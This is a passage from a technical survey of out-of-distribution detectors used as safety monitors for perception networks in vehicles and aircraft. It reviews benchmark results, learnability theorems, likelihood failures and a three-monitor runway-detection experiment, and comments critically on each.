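| IN1k-OOD | 50,000 | 48.2% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 655 | 65.0% |

These figures overstate the performance an engineer can expect, because the researchers picked the best detector for each test set after seeing the results, while an engineer has to choose one in advance.

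Fi-ImageNet-1k, the hardest set, consists of mislabelled images from ImageNet-1k itself. One image, labelled "electric ray", shows a Denison barb, a small fish. Such images are a better guide than the plant images to what a traffic-sign recogniser will encounter, because foreign signs and advertisements can look very much like permitted signs.

The best result on this set came from a vision-language model using a list, written by another AI model, of about 20 close relatives of each known category. It still accepted 51 per cent of the unfamiliar images. When the researchers gave it the correct names of the objects in the test set, that fell to 6 per cent. The model could already tell most of the unfamiliar objects from the known ones but lacked a list that named them. This kind of detector therefore has the same problem as the first premise, because engineers must list unfamiliar objects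 in advance and cannot list those they haven't thought of.

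## Where out-of-distribution detection fails

SMIRK's autoencoder identified images of the construction worker as unfamiliar and rejected them, even though the pedestrian network had already detected him correctly.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) asked how safe a system would be if its detector never confused familiar images with unfamiliar ones. They used networks trained on three collections of small images: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which show everyday things such as animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which shows house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three showed new kinds of object, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial examples. With two network designs, this made 54 cases.

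The researchers knew which set each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect detector and count how many of the network's errors it would have stopped. A network can't correctly classify an object that isn't among its categories, so the sets of new objects should suit the detector best. Even on those sets, the median share of errors stopped was below 93 per cent, and the errors that got through were on familiar images. The detector did worse on altered images and adversarial examples, where it also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

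The 7 per cent figure makes detection look more effective than it would be on the road, because unfamiliar images are far more common in such tests. If 100 of 100,000 frames from the shuttle's camera are unfamiliar, and the network gets all of those wrong along with 1 per cent of the rest, it makes 100 errors on unfamiliar frames and 999 on familiar ones. A perfect detector of unfamiliar frames would stop 100 of these 1,099 errors, or about 9 per cent.

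It is also unclear what a perfect detector should reject. One of the networks classified 94 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 80 per cent at double the brightness factor, 55 per cent at triple and 38 per cent at quadruple. The data do not show at which factor the images leave the training distribution. A detector that rejected every image at double brightness would discard about four correct answers for each error it stopped.

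Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but its score for recognising unfamiliar images did not stand out. An engineer who chose a detector from an ordinary benchmark could therefore pick one that misses more errors.

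Their remedy is to score detectors by the errors they catch, which requires no new detectors and few new data sets. They also suggest fitting a detector only on the training images that the network classifies correctly, which takes almost no extra work. One network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. Leaving out such images raised the average share of errors that a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught from 75 to 77 per cent. About 68 per cent of its alarms were correct either way.

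For a safety argument, it is better for a monitor to detect the component's errors than to detect unfamiliar images. But testers can count errors only on the images they have, so a monitor that catches most errors on worn runways may still miss errors on a resurfaced one. Guérin and colleagues therefore want tests to keep including unfamiliar images.

### What a classifier has no reason to learn

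Most detectors use the features or outputs of the network they monitor. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this cannot work reliably, because a classifier learns only what helps it separate its training categories.

One network learned to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95 per cent accuracy and was then shown dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats', because training had not required the network to tell the two apart. A detector based on the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 53.7 per cent.

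Larger networks learn more features, so Li and colleagues measured how well those features could separate familiar from unfamiliar images at best. They trained a linear classifier on the features of both, although a real detector never sees the unfamiliar images in training. Even with a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet, the classifier fell more than 5 per cent short of a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, a set of images of objects outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better.

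Real detectors did worse than this classifier, largely because most features are irrelevant to any particular comparison. When the researchers kept only the most useful combinations of features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the combinations that worked best for ImageNet-OOD made the detector worse at recognising textures and plants, so engineers would have to know which unfamiliar images to expect before they could choose the right features.

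Confidence scores measure how unsure a network is about which label to choose, and a network can be unsure about a familiar image. Many ImageNet photographs, for instance, show several objects but have one official label. Confidence scores separated such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60 per cent. A network can also be confident about something it has never seen. Its confidence on pictures of striped textures, for example, was indistinguishable from its confidence on familiar images. Across 14 networks, detectors that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar ones on average.

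Not every such acceptance is a mistake. One test used a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A detector using the model's confidence scores accepted over 95 per cent of examples from a different collection, SNLI, which Li and colleagues count as a failure. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three answers, so the model may have got many of the examples right, and accepting those would be correct by Guérin's standard.

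Li and colleagues tried the usual remedies:

- **Training on outliers.** Engineers can train a network to be unsure about a collection of foreign images. This improved detection on most sets of new objects, but accuracy on altered versions of familiar images fell by more than 10 per cent. The shuttle's network might get better at flagging strange objects and worse at reading signs in drizzle.
- **An extra category for everything else.** One network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It then put bottles and cans in "other", but often failed to do so with hamsters and mice.
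- **Measuring disagreement between plausible models.** Several models that fit the training data may disagree about a strange input. But they agree more as the data grow, so this signal fades with more training data, even though strange inputs still exist.

The best reply to Li and colleagues' argument is that detectors often work anyway. Krumpl and colleagues' PRISM uses only the monitored network's features and still did well on a wide range of images. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many categories generally helps. A network trained to recognize 1,000 kinds of object must learn far more distinctions than one trained to recognize three. Their argument therefore shows that good detection isn't guaranteed, which matters a great deal in a safety case, but not that detectors are useless.

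### Likelihoods that favour foreign images

Detectors based on generative models don't depend on a classifier, but they can fail too. In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models can assign higher likelihoods to images from a different dataset than to their training images. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, gave higher likelihoods to the house numbers in SVHN. A detector that rejects images with low likelihoods would therefore accept the house numbers more readily than CIFAR-10 images.

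One explanation is that the most likely image need not be a typical one. Suppose a model in which each of the 196,608 numbers in an image varies independently around mid-grey, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The most likely image is plain grey, but almost every image drawn from the model is about 443 units (the square root of 196,608) from plain grey and has a log-likelihood about 98,000 lower. The grey image would pass any likelihood threshold, although the model would practically never produce it.

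Li and colleagues have a more general explanation. Whether an image x is foreign depends on a ratio,

p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar),

and a model of the training data supplies only the denominator. In their one-dimensional example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar values rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, though 2 is far more likely to be foreign. Its AUROC works out at about 86 per cent. A model centred absurdly far below zero simply treats larger values as more suspicious, and it reaches 92 per cent, the highest possible.

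Deliberately worsening a statistical model's fit to a network's features also steadily improved detection on real images. Improving the model of the training data, which is what engineers would naturally try, can therefore make the detector worse.

Later methods correct for some of this. Ren and colleagues divided the likelihood by a second model's likelihood, which stands in for the missing half of the ratio. Serrà and colleagues adjusted for how simple an image is, because plain images tend to get high likelihoods. Nalisnick and colleagues tested whether inputs were typical instead of likely. Such corrections can put the house numbers on the right side of the threshold. But someone must choose the second model or the definition of "typical", and Li and colleagues note that different definitions lead to very different detectors. They also found that the training loss of a diffusion transformer,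 a modern image generator, could not be used to detect foreign images, so the problem isn't confined to the models of 2018.

### What an algorithm can learn without examples

Finding a better method may not fix all of these failures. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that in some settings no suitable method exists. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) sets out their results more fully.

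In their setting, an algorithm trains on n labelled familiar examples and no unfamiliar ones. In operation, it receives a mixture,

D = (1 − π) · D_in + π · D_out,

where π is the unknown share of unfamiliar inputs. The algorithm has to classify familiar inputs correctly and reject the others. Detection is "learnable" over a set of such situations if one algorithm's expected loss approaches the best achievable as n grows, at a rate that holds for every situation in the set.

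When the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, no algorithm can learn to detect the unfamiliar ones in all possible situations, except in the trivial case where there is no real choice between accepting and rejecting. Suppose distant red blobs make up 10 per cent of familiar images and 50 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of 10,000 images are unfamiliar, there are 990 familiar blobs and 50 unfamiliar ones, so the detector should accept blobs. If half the images are unfamiliar, there are 500 familiar blobs and 2,500 unfamiliar ones, so it should reject them. The training data are the same in both situations, so no algorithm can use them to determine which rule is right.

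Fang and colleagues then assumed that the distributions never overlap. Detection is still not learnable if three conditions hold:

1. The functions that the algorithm can choose from have limited complexity, in the sense of a finite Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension.
2. For every input, at least one of those functions rejects it.
3. There is no limit to how many inputs a function can accept.

Neural networks of a fixed size generally meet the first condition. Limited complexity normally guarantees that a learner will generalise in ordinary classification, but in detection it means that the learner has to fill the gaps between its training examples with a fairly simple rule. An unfamiliar distribution may lie in the gaps that the rule filled wrongly.

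The third condition fails when the number of possible inputs is finite, and Fang and colleagues show that fully connected networks can then learn to detect out-of-distribution inputs. This result applies in principle to digital images, which are finite in number, but it has no practical use for a camera. In the simplest case, with one familiar category, the algorithm must be able to choose almost any division of the inputs into accepted and rejected. A detector this flexible could memorise the familiar images and reject everything else, which works once it has seen nearly all of them, but no training set could include more than a tiny fraction of the possible camera images.

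Fang and colleagues also prove a more useful positive result for the case engineers face, in which the number of training sets is finite. Detection is then learnable exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each familiar distribution, a single function must be almost as good as possible both on familiar inputs and on every unfamiliar distribution that might occur. The condition is plausible when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

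*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) extends the negative results to a weaker, "non-uniform" standard of learning. Even under that standard, detection is not always learnable when the distributions are completely separate. Where detection is learnable, the paper provides algorithms.

These theorems concern the worst case over large sets of distributions, and a town shuttle will meet only some of those distributions. Its domain rules already exclude night and snow. But to rely on the positive results, its engineers would have to say which unfamiliar inputs can still occur and show that all of them look clearly different from the training images. The van with a life-size cyclist on its doors does not look clearly different, and by the first premise, listing every such case is impossible.

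### Near cases and the choice of test images

Benchmark results show the same divide between clear and subtle differences, as Rozumnyi and colleagues found with plants and with close relatives of known categories. Hodge and colleagues call the gap between these near and far cases an open challenge. At present, they report, engineers who find a poorly covered region usually narrow the model's task or shrink its ODD.

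They attribute part of the difficulty to two gaps. The semantic gap lies between what developers intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. For example, the developers of a car's sign reader may want the car to obey every sign a driver must obey, but specify only the permanent ones. Temporary diversion signs will then be unfamiliar inputs, even though the developers meant the car to handle them. The feature gap arises when things with very different meanings have similar shapes and textures, such as a stop sign and a red advertisement.

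Some differences are obvious in the image but irrelevant to the task. Hodge and colleagues cite a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. It should work just as well under black ones, but neural networks are often highly uncertain when the ceiling color changes. Making a detector more sensitive to fine differences tends to make it less tolerant of harmless ones, so tuning it to catch the advertisement may also cause more false alarms about ceilings.

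Because detectors have different weaknesses, their ranking depends on the test images. In Averly and Chao's 2023 comparison of five methods, as described by Hodge and colleagues, the highest softmax probability was the best score overall. In Krumpl and colleagues' comparison three years later, it was 23 percentage points behind the leader. Another study tested 20 detectors and found that training the networks on unreliable labels also made detection clearly worse, in ways that were hard to predict.

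Developers can reduce this dependence by writing the requirement before they choose the detector. Hodge and colleagues recommend a measurable target, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. For the shuttle, the target should also include difficult cases, such as pictures of people on vehicles and signs that resemble permitted ones. If a detector meets the target, developers have some reason to trust it on those cases, but only weak evidence of how it will handle others.

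### A detector that needs its own domain

Christensen and colleagues left neural detectors out of their work on deriving ODDs from data because a learned detector must itself be trained and assured, and in their approach it would need another ODD.

Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian network and its out-of-distribution detector both learned from summer images. On the first morning of frost, engineers can't assume that the detector still works, because it, like the network, may fail on images unlike those it learned from. A second detector could check the first, but it would also have learned from data, so the same doubt would apply to it.

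Engineers can stop this regress by using a monitor simple enough to analyse directly, such as limits on brightness and contrast. These limits are easy to verify but miss most changes in content.

Another approach is to keep an imperfect detector and measure how well its alarms track real errors. Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023), in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, did this for a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. The network that estimated the aircraft's position had been trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began after 20 seconds, its estimates immediately became unreliable, and without protection the aircraft ran off the runway in all 20 runs.

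Their controller plans every movement so that the vehicle can still reach a state where it is safe without the camera. For a delivery drone, that state could be standing on the ground in a field. They set the alarm threshold using conformal prediction, a statistical technique based on ranking. Suppose engineers collect 99 failures and set the threshold at the lowest alarm score among them. If the next failure is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it scores below the threshold is at most 1 in 100.

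This guarantee holds however bad the detector is, because a poor alarm score only makes the vehicle use its fallback more often. The regress stops because no further detector is needed. But the engineers need examples of the new conditions. Sinha and colleagues have in mind a few trial runs before deployment, for instance when an aircraft whose network was trained on American runways moves to Europe. They needed far fewer images for this than they had used to train the network. Engineers can't learn from trials in rain how the detector will behave in snow, and the method also depends on some other measurement staying accurate when the camera fails.

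### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested domain rules, input statistics and a check on the model's internals together, using the task of finding a runway in an image. They trained a small object detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, all taken inside the 2024 landing cone, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, reported one that wasn't there or drew its box too inaccurately. The area shared by the drawn and true boxes had to be at least 70 per cent of the total area they covered, which is stricter than the usual 50 per cent. The network failed on 20.2 per cent of the test images.

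The domain monitor checked whether the aircraft was inside the cone. The input monitor measured brightness, saturation, number of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are), and rejected an image if any of these was extreme compared with the training set. The third monitor resembled Outside-the-Box, with boxes fitted only to the network's internal values for correct detections.

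The researchers measured residual hazard, the share of all images that the network got wrong and the monitors accepted, and availability cost, the share of all images that the network got right and the monitors rejected. The last column is the sum of the errors stopped and the availability cost.

| Monitors | Errors stopped | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
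| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0 |
| Domain rules | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 0.205 |
| Input statistics | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.191 |
| Model internals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 0.106 |
| Rules and statistics | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 0.349 |
| Rules and internals | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 0.277 |
| Statistics and internals | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 0.273 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 0.408 |

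Together the monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, but they rejected 41 per cent of all images. Rejecting the same number at random would have cut it to about 0.120. The network had got 22 per cent of the images that the domain rules rejected wrong, and 21 per cent of those that the input statistics rejected, hardly more than its error rate on the whole set. Only the check on model internals was clearly better than chance, as the network had got 38 per cent of the images it rejected wrong.

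Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement one another, because their combined gain (0.097) is close to the sum of their separate gains (0.127). This is weaker evidence than it seems, since three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch largely different errors.

The domain rules rejected only images outside the landing cone, where nobody had promised that the network would work, so an engineer may not count those rejections against the rules. The cone marks where the engineers intend the system to operate, but the network performed almost as well outside it. It was right on 78 per cent of the images outside the cone and 80 per cent of those inside.

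In a second experiment, the researchers corrupted the test images in five ways at three levels of severity. They left out the domain rules, which can't detect such changes. The input monitor appeared to do extremely well, with a residual hazard of zero in 6 of the 15 conditions. This table shows four of those six and two others.

| Corruption | Network's error rate | Residual hazard | Availability cost | All images rejected |
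|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital noise, mild | 0.319 | 0.000 | 0.679 | 0.998 |
| Digital noise, severe | 0.816 | 0.000 | 0.184 | 1.000 |
| Defocus blur, medium | 0.421 | 0.000 | 0.579 | 1.000 |
| Brightness, severe | 0.605 | 0.000 | 0.395 | 1.000 |
| Fog, severe | 0.293 | 0.012 | 0.666 | 0.947 |
| Frosted blur, medium | 0.386 | 0.327 | 0.134 | 0.194 |

In all six zero-hazard conditions, the monitor rejected practically every image. That was sensible under severe noise, when the network was wrong four times out of five. But under mild noise the network was still right on 68 per cent of images, and the monitor rejected nearly all of those too. Medium frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the monitor rejected about as many images as it had when they were clean, and caught fewer errors than random rejection would have.

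The check on model internals had been the best of the three on clean images, but under severe noise it stopped only about 6 per cent of the network's errors, probably because the noise disturbed the internal values it relied on. The input monitor caught all of the errors under that noise, which is the clearest support for the claim that the monitors complement one another. Dario and colleagues recommend filtering out corrupted images first, then using the check on internals for subtler cases. They consider a high rejection rate acceptable for such corruptions, which are fairly rare in practice.

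They do not consider the system's availability on ordinary images good enough for safety-critical use. With all three monitors running, the system rejected 39 per cent of the clean images that the network had processed correctly. The network was still wrong on more than one in six of the images the system accepted.
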